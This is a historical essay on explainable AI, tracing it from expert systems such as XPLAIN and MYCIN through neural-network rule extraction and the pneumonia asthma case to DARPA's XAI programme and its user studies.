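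In Swartout's sample session with XPLAIN, the program first asks about potassium. When the physician asks why, it replies that it is anticipating digitalis poisoning. Low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, so the program will reduce the dose if potassium is low. When the physician asks "why?" again about calcium, the program gives a shorter answer. High calcium also increases automaticity, so the program will reduce the dose as it would for low potassium.

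XPLAIN assembled these answers from the Writer's record. It took the opening sentence from the goal above the current step and the medical reasons from the facts that had matched the principle. The last sentence was the principle's method with the blanks filled in. Labels on the method marked the bookkeeping steps so the program could leave them out. Swartout credits the improvement mainly to the record, since the routines that produced the English had changed little.

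A physician who doubts the advice now knows which medical claim to dispute. But the record shows only that the program follows from the domain model, which could be wrong. XPLAIN was also small. It reproduced major portions of the old advisor, and in 1981 it covered three of the factors that make patients sensitive to digitalis. Swartout first planned to write the design record by hand because he feared automatic programming was too hard. He came to suspect that the real difficulty in both tasks was representing the knowledge, so that solving one would make the other much easier, though he acknowledged that this was still a conjecture.

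### "Explainable" and "maintainable"

Swartout moved to the Information Sciences Institute of the University of Southern California, where the approach grew into the Explainable Expert Systems project. In 1985 he published *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems* with Neches and Moore. The paper traced the difficulty of explaining and maintaining these systems to the same cause, the failure to record the knowledge and reasoning behind their design. A user deciding whether to follow a recommendation needs to know the reason for it, as does a programmer who wants to change the rule that produced it, perhaps years after the rule's author has left.

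Earlier titles had treated explanation as something a program came with. Swartout's 1977 paper was called *A Digitalis Therapy Advisor with Explanations*, and Clancey published one the same year on an antibiotic selector "which provides for explanations". Swartout's 1981 paper describes the idea of an explainable system but doesn't use the adjective. By 1985 the word named a property of the whole system that designers had to plan for from the start. The 1985 paper shows that researchers were using "explainable" in this sense by then, but an earlier use may well exist in a report or thesis.

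The project's final report, by Paris, explains how a design record helps with maintenance. In a conventional expert system, a single fact may affect many rules, and a programmer who changes it has to find them all and check how they interact. In the new framework, the programmer changes the fact or the general principle, and an automatic program writer derives the system again. The programmer can also use the explanations to check what the system contains. Explanation was therefore still used for debugging, but also for the wider job of keeping a system usable as its knowledge changed.

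Paris illustrates the framework with the Program Enhancement Advisor, which suggests improvements to LISP programs. In a sample session, it recommends replacing the command `setq` with `setf`. The user asks why, and the program replies that the change will make the code easier to maintain. When the user asks why again, the program explains its last statement by saying that `setf` is more general, because it can assign values to more kinds of storage location. MYCIN would have interpreted the second "why" as a question about the next goal up, and explained why anyone would want maintainable code. The user then asks about a technical term in the advisor's answer, receives a definition and types "Huh?", so the program tries examples.

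Paris concedes that some readers will disagree that `setf` makes code easier to maintain, but thinks the reason is especially important to them because it shows the basis for the recommendation. This is a good argument for giving reasons even when they don't persuade. The example favors this argument, though, because the user is a programmer who can judge the reason without help.

DARPA paid for this work through NASA's Ames Research Center, and returned to the subject with a much larger programme in 2016. The publications that Paris credits to the contract date from 1987 to 1993. DARPA also funded a separate project at Ohio State University from 1985 to 1989, under its Strategic Computing Program. *Explanation and the Theory of Expert Problem Solving* (Chandrasekaran, 1990) gives two reasons for wanting good explanations: they help people judge whether to accept a system's conclusions, and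 they make its knowledge base and reasoning easier to debug. A later chapter adds the aim of convincing users that the conclusions are reasonable. This differs from helping them judge, since a convincing explanation can support a bad conclusion.

By this time the distinction between a trace and a justification had become part of a general scheme. Chandrasekaran separates three types of explanation, using an imaginary program that advises on economic policy:

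| Type | The user's question | The program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Why do you recommend a tax cut here? | The rule requires high inflation and a trade deficit, and both are present. |
| Justification | Why would a tax cut reduce a trade deficit? | It encourages saving and investment, which raise production, lower prices and increase exports. |
| Strategy | Why not raise tariffs? | That has political costs, and the program considers politically easier plans first. |

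Chandrasekaran also allows for explanations that don't depend on how the program reached its decision. A program with no record of its reasoning, or with one that users could not understand, could construct a separate argument that its answer is right. He compares this to a mathematical proof, which can persuade readers without showing how the mathematician discovered the result. His own group concentrated on explanations drawn from the program's actual reasoning.

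The Southern California group would not have accepted such a substitute. In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) put fidelity first among nine requirements, because people can trust an explanation only if it accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning. The other eight include natural language, answers to follow-up questions and sensitivity to what the user already knows. None of the nine concerns people who are affected by a system's advice but don't use the system, and the aims of the Ohio State project don't mention them either.

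### Explanation as a conversation

Many expert systems still relied on traces. Gilbert (1989) argues in *Explanation and dialogue* that these were useful for debugging a knowledge base but of limited value to most users. A trace describes one case, and to learn anything general from it, the reader has to know the rules well enough to tell which details mattered. Typical users, unlike the people who built the knowledge base, did not. Traces also tended to be long and repetitive, and they followed the structure of the program's knowledge instead of the reader's.

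One early remedy was to edit the trace. Weiner's 1980 system, BLAH, kept a list of what the user presumably knew already, left those parts out of its explanations and broke complicated explanations into smaller ones. Such editing depends on knowing the user, and Gilbert doubted that a program could learn enough about the user from a typical session to do it well. Categories such as "novice" and "expert" were too broad to help much, and he thought attempts to infer people's plans wrongly assumed that they usually had definite plans.

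He proposed making explanation a conversation. In ordinary talk, people assume they will be understood, without first finding out everything the listener knows, and fill in what is missing when the listener looks puzzled or asks "What?". A program could do the same if it let users interrupt, ask follow-up questions and say what they already knew. Moore and Paris were working on part of this. Their program stored a plan of each explanation that recorded the purpose of each sentence. When a user did not understand, the program could use the plan to choose a different approach and avoid repeating itself.

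Gilbert's group had built an expert system that advised people on social security benefits. This brought explanation closer to people who, like the loan applicant, have a personal stake in the result. But the program explained its own advice, not a decision made by a government department.

There was little evidence that users benefited from this work. Clancey's experience building GUIDON suggested that traces did little for students, but he reports no measurements. Swartout's trials showed what people wanted to ask, but he answered the questions himself, so the trials could not show whether a program's answers would have helped. Paris's list of the project's achievements includes demonstration systems, one of them for cardiac intensive care, and influence on other researchers, but no trial with users. The case for dialogue rested largely on studies of people advising each other. Moore and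 Paris note that the people seeking advice in these studies often failed to understand the first explanation.

Research on whether users wanted explanations had produced inconsistent results. Gilbert reports that explanation is common throughout conversations between people, but that people using computers rarely asked for it, even in experiments where a hidden person played the part of the computer. He suggests that users may not have expected a useful answer, or may have felt awkward about talking to a machine. Existing systems also gave them little reason to ask. He thinks people mostly want an explanation when something surprises them and they can't account for it themselves. If so, the number of requests is a poor measure of how much explanations matter, since an explanation that someone needs only once may still be very important.

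By 1993 Clancey had also come to see explanation as a kind of negotiation. He wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed that experts had knowledge that users lacked, so explaining meant passing it down. If he had thought differently in 1975, he would have given MYCIN to medical students before building GUIDON, and challenged them to find cases where it failed and explain why.

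## Neural networks: explanation for verification and quality control, 1988–1998

MYCIN could answer WHY by printing a rule because people had written its rules, but a trained neural network has no rules to print. It consists of simple units, each of which multiplies its numerical inputs by weights, adds up the results and sends on an output that depends on the total. In a network trained to diagnose heart disease, the information learned in training is spread across all the weights, and few of them correspond to anything a cardiologist would recognise.

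A developer can still record every step of the calculation. The trace would be perfectly faithful, but as a long list of multiplications and additions, it would be as useless to the developer as to the cardiologist. MYCIN's programmers could always read their own code, even when doctors couldn't. The people who train a network have no such advantage over its users. Baron's *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, a survey from the 1990s, describes networks as black boxes whose decisions nobody can explain.

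### Certifying a network

Engineers verify and validate software before installing it in an aircraft or a ship's engine room. Carnegie Mellon University's *Verification and Validation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) defines verification as checking that the developers solved the problem correctly, and validation as checking that they solved the correct problem. Both checks are easier if someone can read the program and compare it with a written specification. A neural network has no readable program, and its specification is often just the examples it learned from.

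In the Aston University master's thesis *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, Paven (1996) studied how to check systems that contain neural networks, since every part of a safety-critical system must be dependable. Fischer (1997) worked on the same problem, and Lloyd's Register, best known for inspecting and certifying ships, paid the tuition fees.

Peterson's 1993 paper was about verification and validation. Beaudouin and colleagues cite it for its claim that trust in a network's reliability requires understanding its inner workings. Johnson and Picton (1993) linked the same ideas in the subtitle of *Safety-critical neural computing*, which begins "explanation and verification".

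The debatable step in Peterson's argument is from reliability to inner workings, since engineers might hope to establish reliability by testing alone. *Establishing safety criteria for artificial neural networks* explains why testing did not satisfy safety specialists. Test sets give an overall error rate, but that rate does not show whether a network that is wrong once in a thousand cases is wrong at random or every time an engine overheats. Engineers who cannot analyse the network have trouble identifying and controlling potential hazards, or giving assurance that it meets its requirements.

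Not everyone accepted this. The patent *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software* compares a network that has finished training, and has no internal feedback, to a look-up table, because both turn inputs into outputs. On this view, engineers who can certify the table can certify the network without understanding its weights, given a testing procedure that guarantees its behaviour. This argument works well for a network that replaces a known table of values, but helps much less where developers chose a network because nobody knew the right outputs in advance, as in most medical prediction.

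Explanation for certification does more than aid debugging, because the developer must answer to an outside certifier. But the certifier needs to know whether a product works, and does not owe passengers an explanation. Beaudouin and colleagues classify much of the 1990s work on explanation as a response to such operational requirements, which they distinguish from legal ones.

### Michie's three criteria

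Donald Michie of the University of Edinburgh wanted readable results for a different reason. In 1988 he proposed three criteria for machine learning, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) applies to current systems that do scientific research. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it learns from data. The strong criterion also requires it to express what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as rules. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must teach people what it has learned, and they must then perform better than if they had studied the data themselves. An ordinary neural network meets only the weak criterion.

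Symbols alone do not make a result understandable. In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, Michie describes Alen Shapiro's experiment on a chess ending in which White has a king and a pawn about to become a queen, and Black has a king and a rook. There are 209,718 of these positions with White to move. A program that learned directly from basic features of the board produced a decision tree, a branching series of tests, with 83 nodes. Every test was explicit, but Michie calls the tree "an end-game theory for Martians" and useless to humans.

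Shapiro then built a second version with a chess master, who named eight intermediate concepts, such as a delay in White queening the pawn. The program learned a small tree for each concept. Specialists who questioned this version felt that it had a better grasp of the ending than they did.

Michie accepted black boxes only for the lowest levels of a machine-made theory. He wanted people to learn from the levels above, and his examples come from expert skill and science rather than certification. In one example, a program analysed 55 drugs and produced 59 rules about which would work better. Researchers condensed these by hand into seven rules that were easier to understand and more accurate, at about 85 per cent against about 67 per cent for programs alone.

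The great merit of the ultra-strong criterion is that researchers can test it by measuring whether people perform better after the explanation, though they were slow to do so. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* credits Muggleton and colleagues with the first experimental demonstration, which used logic programs as the explanations, according to *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025). The 2025 paper also tested explanations written by language models and concludes that they are not yet enough to teach people a strategy for active learning.

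### Turning weights into rules

Neural networks had no explicit rules, so researchers looked for ways to extract rules from trained networks. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) reviewed these methods in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* and warned that trained networks might fall short of their full potential without some form of explanation. Researchers in the field knew about the earlier work on expert systems, and the survey cites a 1977 paper on production rules in a consultation program and Gilbert's 1989 paper on dialogue.

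Researchers wanted extracted rules for several purposes. Those closest to Peterson's concern were safety and software verification, since an engineer can check a rule against a requirement, and debugging, since a developer can look for a rule that makes no sense. Other purposes had little to do with faults: scientists hoped to find unnoticed relationships in their data, and builders of expert systems hoped to get rules without interviewing experts.

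A small example shows how a unit can become a rule. Suppose that one unit in a bank's credit network signals "high risk" when its total exceeds 3.5. It has four inputs, each of which is 1 if the statement is true of the applicant and 0 if it is false:

| Input | Weight |
|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year | 2.1 |
| Has been in the present job for less than a year | 1.9 |
| Has debts above half of yearly income | 2.0 |
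| Applied by post | 0.1 |

The first three weights are nearly equal, so an analyst can treat each as 2.0. One of them is not enough to pass 3.5, but two are. The weight for applying by post is too small to change the result in any combination, so the analyst can drop it. This leaves a rule that a loan officer could read: the unit signals high risk if at least two of the three statements are true. Researchers call this an m-of-n rule, here with m = 2 and n = 3. In this case the rule matches the unit exactly, which anyone can confirm by adding up the weights for each of the sixteen possible combinations.

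Without "at least", the analyst would need three rules, one for each pair of statements. A unit that needs any five of ten conditions would require 252 rules. Craven and Shavlik report in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* that methods limited to plain "and" rules typically produced rule sets far too complex to understand.

Unlike those in the example, a real network's weights may not fall into neat groups, and a unit's output usually rises smoothly instead of switching on at a threshold. Several extraction methods relied on a threshold being a good enough approximation. Many others worked only on networks with a special structure or training procedure, which ruled out most networks already in use. Units in the middle of a network also take their inputs from other units, so a rule for one of them may read "at least two of units 4, 7 and 9", which explains nothing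 until somebody works out what those units respond to.

Approximate rules have a drawback for verification, because an engineer who approves the rule has not necessarily approved the network. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun developed validity interval analysis, which addressed this more directly by checking whether a proposed rule was consistent with the network. According to Craven and Shavlik, though, Thrun had no procedure for finding a concise set of rules to check.

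### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik, at the University of Wisconsin, avoided the weights altogether. Their program, TREPAN, treats a network as a black box that will classify any case put to it, and builds a decision tree that imitates the answers. The method therefore works for any network, and in principle for other kinds of opaque model. It has five main steps:

1. **Relabel the data.** TREPAN runs every training example through the network and replaces the true answer with the network's. If the network misclassifies a patient, the tree should copy the mistake.
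2. **Choose where to grow.** For each unfinished branch, TREPAN estimates how many cases reach it and how often the tree already agrees with the network there. It then extends the branch with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). A branch that 10 per cent of cases reach, with 60 per cent agreement, scores 0.04. It takes priority over one that 40 per cent reach with 95 per cent agreement, which scores 0.02.
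3. **Invent more cases.** An ordinary tree-building program runs short of examples as it moves down the tree. TREPAN makes up new ones that satisfy all the tests above the branch, and obtains the network's answer for each. In the experiments it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing a test.
4. **Choose a test.** TREPAN finds the single condition that best separates the network's classes, then tries to improve it by adding conditions, which turns it into an m-of-n test.
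5. **Stop.** A branch ends when almost all the cases that reach it very probably belong to one class. The user can also limit the size of the whole tree, and the experiments allowed at most fifteen tests.

The invented cases are a possible weakness. TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, according to how common it is in the training data, so it can combine values that seldom or never occur together. The tree then uses some of its few tests to imitate the network in situations that will not arise.

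Craven and Shavlik measured the tree's fidelity to the network, which is the percentage of test cases that both put in the same class. Fidelity differs from accuracy, the percentage that a model classifies correctly. They compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that builds a tree directly from the data, on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising two kinds of DNA sequence, and classifying members of Congress by their votes.

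| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in tree, C4.5 / TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
| DNA: promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| DNA: protein-coding regions | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

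The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. This is slightly surprising, because both kinds of tree are readable and the TREPAN trees did better without ever seeing the true answers. *Understanding Time-Series Networks* reports a similar outcome in a later application, where a TREPAN tree was as accurate as a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark.

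The trees were less reliable as explanations of the networks. On promoters, the tree and the network disagreed about one test case in seven, so an engineer who relied on the tree would often mispredict the network's output. Fidelity, like an overall error rate, is an average and does not show where the disagreements fall. Even when the tree and the network gave the same answer, the network may have relied on different features from those in the tree.

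The evidence that people could understand the trees was indirect. Craven and Shavlik found comprehensibility hard to measure, so they counted the tests in each tree and the symbols in each test. TREPAN's trees for heart disease and promoters contained more symbols than C4.5's. These counts would not have met Michie's ultra-strong criterion, which depends on what people can do after reading the explanation.

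Fidelity nevertheless remained in use as a measure. In *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues (2021) still list fidelity and accuracy as usual measures for evaluating a readable model that imitates a black box. The later tools LIME and SHAP also explain a model by querying it, at least in their most general forms.

### The asthma rule

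In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which would save money and spare those patients the dangers of a hospital stay. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project.

Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. The project measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset, the network scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted features. On another, the network led by only about 0.02.

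The project also tried a program that learned readable rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but the researchers noticed that one of its rules assigned a lower risk of dying from pneumonia to patients with a history of asthma, even though doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

The program's statistics were correct. Asthmatics in the data had died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which was very effective. In slides from a 2017 talk, *Transparent ML*, Caruana adds that asthmatics also tend to seek treatment sooner. Because the data recorded outcomes for patients who had received this care, a model trained on them could have advised hospitals to send asthmatics home, where they would not receive it.

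A test set could not have exposed the problem, because the test patients had received the same care and showed the same pattern. In engineering terms, the models might have passed verification and failed validation, because they predicted the risk of death under existing treatment, while the hospitals needed to know the risk before deciding on treatment. This is the best evidence from the period for Peterson's view that reliability on known cases is not enough, and the comparison with a look-up table does not address it.

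The researchers knew they could repair the network, for example by removing asthma from the inputs or retraining it without asthmatic patients. But they rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received prompt treatment, for instance, the network might rate them as safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the weight responsible and change it.

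Later work on one of the datasets suggests that the worry was justified. Caruana and colleagues analysed 14,199 patients with a newer kind of readable model, which draws a separate graph for each feature's effect and adds a few graphs for pairs of features. The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspect that the cause was again earlier and more aggressive care. The newer model scored 0.858 on this dataset, against 0.843 for logistic regression, so it recovered most of the network's small advantage.

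Nobody reports having seen the neural network make the dangerous mistake that people often attribute to it when they retell the case. The 2015 paper states as fact that the network had learned the asthma rule, while Caruana writes in the slides that it "probably did". The account also comes from a participant who was introducing his own method twenty years later. Even so, the team's reason for not fielding the network is clear enough. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that, despite the network's accuracy on test data, they knew a black box was risky for such predictions.

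Rule extraction might not have helped. The readable rules came from a separate program trained on the same kind of data, and they did not describe the network. A TREPAN tree with fifteen tests could easily have left out asthma, and if asthmatics were a small share of the patients, its fidelity would have dropped very little. If the tree had included the asthma rule, a high fidelity score would have confirmed only that the network followed it, and someone who knew medicine would still have had to notice that the rule was dangerous.

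### Why interest declined

By 1998 the limits of extraction were familiar. In *Truth will come to light*, Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) observe that most techniques still extracted only rules, and only from feedforward networks, where signals travel in one direction. Small trees left things out, and large ones were as hard to read as Shapiro's chess tree.

Beaudouin and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of explaining networks contributed to the decline of machine-learning research during the periods known as AI winters. The pneumonia project shows that this difficulty could keep a network out of use, but the difficulty cannot have driven the whole field towards readable models. Caruana and colleagues list methods that arrived in the following two decades, such as random forests and boosted trees. These methods combine many decision trees into one prediction and are nearly as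 opaque as networks.

A more likely reason is that accuracy was easier to measure than comprehensibility. A researcher could quickly show that a new method was more accurate, but showing that people understood it better would have required an experiment with people. Michie was already complaining in 1995 that his field was preoccupied with performance. Definitions of machine learning from that decade tended to keep his weak criterion and drop the other two.

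## How "Explainable AI" became the name of a field, 2004–2021

*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) is the earliest paper known to use the name "Explainable AI". It describes Full Spectrum Command, a training game for the US Army. The Institute for Creative Technologies at the University of Southern California built the game with a commercial game developer. The paper lists MYCIN and the Explainable Expert Systems project among its inspirations.

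### Questioning a simulated soldier

The trainee plays a captain commanding about 120 soldiers fighting in a town. The captain plans a mission, watches it from the ground, changes orders where necessary, and then goes over the results with an instructor. The Army calls this last phase an after-action review.

Captains give orders to platoons of about 30 to 50 soldiers, and the game's AI works out the details. If the order is to clear a building, the AI sends one squad to secure the perimeter and others to make the assault. It then plans the assault by floor and room, down to where each soldier should stand. Soldiers also react to events such as enemy fire without waiting for orders. A trainee might therefore see little connection between an order and what a particular soldier did. Van Lent and colleagues worried that trainees would think their orders made no difference, or would blame the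 software for their own mistakes.

Their solution was a log. The game recorded every shot, every new or altered unit and every new or altered task, with the time of each. A mission lasted between half an hour and two hours and produced thousands or tens of thousands of records. During the review, the Explainable AI component used them to mark important events on a timeline, such as a platoon's first contact with the enemy. It also reconstructed the state of each unit at any moment in the replay, so that the trainee could click on a friendly soldier and choose from five questions:

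- What is the platoon's mission?
- What is the status of the mission?
- How is the platoon organised for the task?
- How many soldiers are in the platoon?
- How much ammunition does it have?

Suppose the trainee pauses the replay because half of the second platoon seems to be doing nothing. The trainee clicks on one of its soldiers, asks about the mission and learns that the platoon is clearing a building by securing the perimeter and then assaulting. The trainee then asks about the status and learns that the first squad is still securing the perimeter while the second waits to assault, so the waiting soldiers are following orders.

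The system could not explain to a trainee why the perimeter had to come first, because its programmers had written down how to clear a building but not the reasons for doing it that way. Clancey had found the same gap in MYCIN's tetracycline rule. Van Lent and colleagues proposed a remedy much like Swartout's. A planning program would work out the soldiers' behaviour from basic principles, and the system would answer "why" by retracing the plan.

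Early versions of the game also answered questions about squads and four-soldier fire teams. The developers removed these questions, partly to keep captains focused on their platoons and partly because the answers revealed behaviour that did not follow Army doctrine. Those answers would have been useful for debugging the simulation, but they could have taught trainees the wrong tactics.

The Army tried the game in courses for infantry captains at Fort Benning from the summer of 2002. In an evaluation the following year, 60 per cent of the soldiers thought the game had high training value and 18 per cent thought it had little or none. The evaluation did not cover the explanations, so it is not known whether they helped.

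Word Spy, a dictionary of new words, also gives the 2004 paper as its earliest example of the name. An older example may exist, particularly since the developers delivered the finished game in February 2003 and could have used the name before they published. Word Spy defines XAI as a form of AI based on machine learning, but this definition does not fit its first example, because programmers wrote the simulated soldiers' tasks by hand.

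### Other simulators, and what they failed to record

In 2005 the institute rebuilt the tool to work with more than one simulator. *Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring*, by Gomboc, Solomon and colleagues, describes how the tool was connected to Full Spectrum Command and a second military system, OneSAF. The new version kept its own database of the tasks soldiers could perform, the starting situation and the changing state of the simulated world. Trainees could now question individual soldiers, including enemy soldiers, and the questions on the menu depended on the moment in the replay. For example, they could ask what a soldier was shooting at only if he had just fired.

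In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, Lane, Core and colleagues give an example in which a trainee investigates the death of an enemy soldier called Gligoric. At 2:26 on the mission clock, Gligoric reports that he is unhurt. At 4:16 he reports that he is withdrawing and, when the trainee asks about his health, that he has been killed. The trainee then goes back to 2:32 and turns to Private Evans, whose team has orders to clear a room in the post office. Evans is moving into position outside the door and shooting at someone 125 metres to the north-north-east. This may well have been Gligoric, but the trainee has to work that out.

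The rebuilt tool still could not answer any "why" questions. When a team threw a grenade into a room before entering, the purpose was to suppress enemy fire, but OneSAF did not record that purpose. Some of the most interesting decisions, such as who should go in first, were made in ordinary program code that the tool could not interpret.

Gomboc and colleagues noticed that the source code of Full Spectrum Command contained a lot of debugging output, almost all of it switched off, and that much of it would have been valuable for explanations. But trainees could not have used it in raw form. In one log extract, the game created a task and updated it four times within 0.002 seconds. A programmer would recognise that the game was setting up a single task, but a literal explanation would suggest that a soldier kept changing his mind.

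They advised designers to record the goal of each action, the conditions that allow it and its expected effects, in a form that other programs can read. Logs should distinguish orders from plans and from reflexes, record what triggered each reaction, and group together the small steps that make up one action. For automatic tutoring, the log should also include the trainee's clicks and menu choices, since aimless clicking can show that someone is lost. Adding all this to a finished simulator would mean rebuilding much of it, so they wanted designers to plan for explanation from the start, as Neches, Swartout and Moore had argued twenty years earlier.

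Training remained the main purpose, but Gomboc and colleagues also list uses of a full explanation system for debugging and for checking that simulated soldiers behave realistically. None of the uses they list involves accountability to the public.

### DARPA's programme

Word Spy has no example of the name between 2004 and 2016, when DARPA announced a research programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence. It is unclear whether DARPA took the name from the Army project.

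Gunning (2016) presented the plan to researchers that August in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Gunning wrote that machine learning had produced powerful systems, but that their models were "opaque, non-intuitive, and difficult for people to understand". The systems would be less effective unless they could explain their decisions to users, and Gunning thought the issue especially important for the Department of Defense.

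The intended user was someone who depends on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions. One example was an analyst who has to decide which items to pursue after software picks them out from a mass of images and video. Another was an operator who sends autonomous aircraft on missions and reviews their behaviour afterwards, much as the captain did in Full Spectrum Command. Both should be able to find out why the system did something, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds or fails, and when to trust it. Helping them correct its mistakes was an optional aim, which Gunning marked "perhaps" in his slides and listed as "extra credit" among the measures of success.

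These users had to answer for what they did with the advice. *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (TechTalks, 2019), an interview with the programme's manager, describes an intelligence analyst who must sign the algorithm's recommendation and would take the blame if it were wrong. The MYCIN group had made the same point about doctors. This accountability is within an organisation, and the analyst is the one who needs the explanation.

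DARPA expected to fund eight to twelve development teams at $800,000 to $2 million a year each, or $6.4 million to $24 million a year in total. Each team had to combine machine learning with research on how people use computers, and deliver a model and an interface that explained it. Another team would study the psychology of explanation, and a separate evaluator would measure the results.

Gunning set out three technical strategies. The first, deep explanation, was to change neural networks so that they learned features people could understand. The second was to improve models that were already readable. The third, model induction, was to treat any model as a black box and infer a simpler one from its behaviour, as TREPAN had done in the 1990s.

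The plan assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Gunning's chart showed deep learning as the most accurate but least explainable method and decision trees as the reverse, and the programme aimed to find methods that did better on both. The chart was labelled "notional", meaning that it wasn't plotted from measurements. The trade-off was a reasonable guess for images and video, where neural networks were far more accurate, but a poor guide to the pneumonia data, where a readable model had nearly matched the network.

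Some of the programme's own results weakened the assumption. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, Gunning's successor as manager, describes Guided Zoom, a technique from the University of California, Berkeley. Guided Zoom uses an explanation method to find the parts of an image that led to a classification, and compares them with the evidence the network relied on in training. If the two don't match, it can change the classification. Accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on pictures of birds, from 86.9 to 88.3 on dogs and from 87.5 to 88.9 on aircraft. An explanation method can therefore make a network more accurate without making it easier to understand.

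### What 12,700 participants showed

The programme ran from 2017 to 2021. Gunning had wanted every team to work on common test problems in the second phase, but DARPA dropped this plan and used a wider range of tasks, which makes the teams' results hard to compare. About 12,700 people took part in the user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, and the other 10,800 worked unsupervised, many through online services.

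According to Turek, users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave decisions alone. This preference is weak evidence that the explanations were useful, since people may like an explanation that doesn't help them do their work. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They were most useful when the AI was wrong. Turek doesn't give effect sizes for these findings, so they are better treated as rules of thumb.

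One study tested whether radiologists could understand a program that looked for collapsed lungs in medical images. The program, which Rutgers University developed with GE Healthcare, explained each decision by showing similar images from its training data. The radiologists were better at predicting the program's answer than at identifying the condition. This suggests they had learned how the program behaved, including where it went wrong. Turek lists both radiologists and the program's developers among those who could use the explanations.

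Debugging was a larger part of the results than of the original plan. A team at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for finding "poisoned" image classifiers, which an attacker has trained to give a wrong answer whenever a hidden trigger appears in the picture. In September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the best automatic detectors.

The list of intended users had also grown. Turek's slides include developers, who use explanations to refine a system, and policymakers and regulators, who want to know whether the system's pattern of decisions is defensible and lawful. In the refused loan example, the list covers the developer, the loan officer and the regulator, but still leaves out the applicant.

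### An experiment with StarCraft

Charles River Analytics, a research company in Massachusetts, led one of the teams. The company's *From Tools to Trusted Teammates* puts its four-year contract at close to $8 million. The team worked with agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

Its first agent played Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent seemed skilful, dodging down a side path at the last moment. The team wanted to explain such moves with counterfactuals, such as that the agent would have carried on if the enemy had not been there. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, report that they could not get a sensible explanation from the system and spent a long time debugging it before they suspected the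 agent. When they removed enemies, or marked parts of the board as already covered, the agent's score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general strategy to explain. They compare it to an actor who leaves the stage because the script says so. Ordinary tests had missed the fault because they used the same situations as the training.

The team then tried telling users how far to trust the agent. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, graphed two quantities during each game. One was the gap between the agent's predicted score and the score it later earned. The other was the distance between the current position and the most similar one from its training, as the network represented them. A panel also showed how the agent would perform after slight changes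 to the board.

Eighteen people watched the agents play, some with these explanations and some without. On a five-point scale, those with explanations gave an average rating of 4.02 for acceptance, against 2.67 for the others, a statistically significant difference. Their average for trust was 3.32 against 2.6, which just missed significance (p = 0.058), although the abstract claims a significant increase in both. The group with explanations was hardly better at predicting how well an agent would do. This is awkward for a programme that wanted *appropriate* trust, because the agents were brittle and a user who trusted them more without predicting them better might be worse off.

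The final experiment used the strategy game StarCraft II and gave people a reason to understand their AI partner. Each player defended a base with two groups of five marines against waves of three alien "roaches" of differing strength. The player could control both groups or hand one to the AI. Each surviving marine earned 20 points, and the condition of the base was worth up to 100 more.

The researchers deliberately gave the AI faults, so that it did badly in about a third of the waves. One version stopped shooting and walked towards the enemy whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. To play well, players had to learn when to use the AI and when not to.

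To explain the AI's actions, the team built a separate model of what caused them, using ideas a player would recognise, such as a unit's health or position. An explanation could be, for instance, that the AI would have retreated if a certain enemy's health had been 50 per cent higher. Players went through recorded games with an experimenter, read the explanations aloud and then explored others on their own.

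The team measured performance and understanding when people played alone, with the AI before seeing explanations, and with the AI afterwards. Both improved after people saw the explanations, and the team found no evidence of a significant improvement without them. Players got better at choosing when to hand over control. Some also moved their own marines to lure enemies out of the bottom left quarter, so that the situation in which the AI failed never arose.

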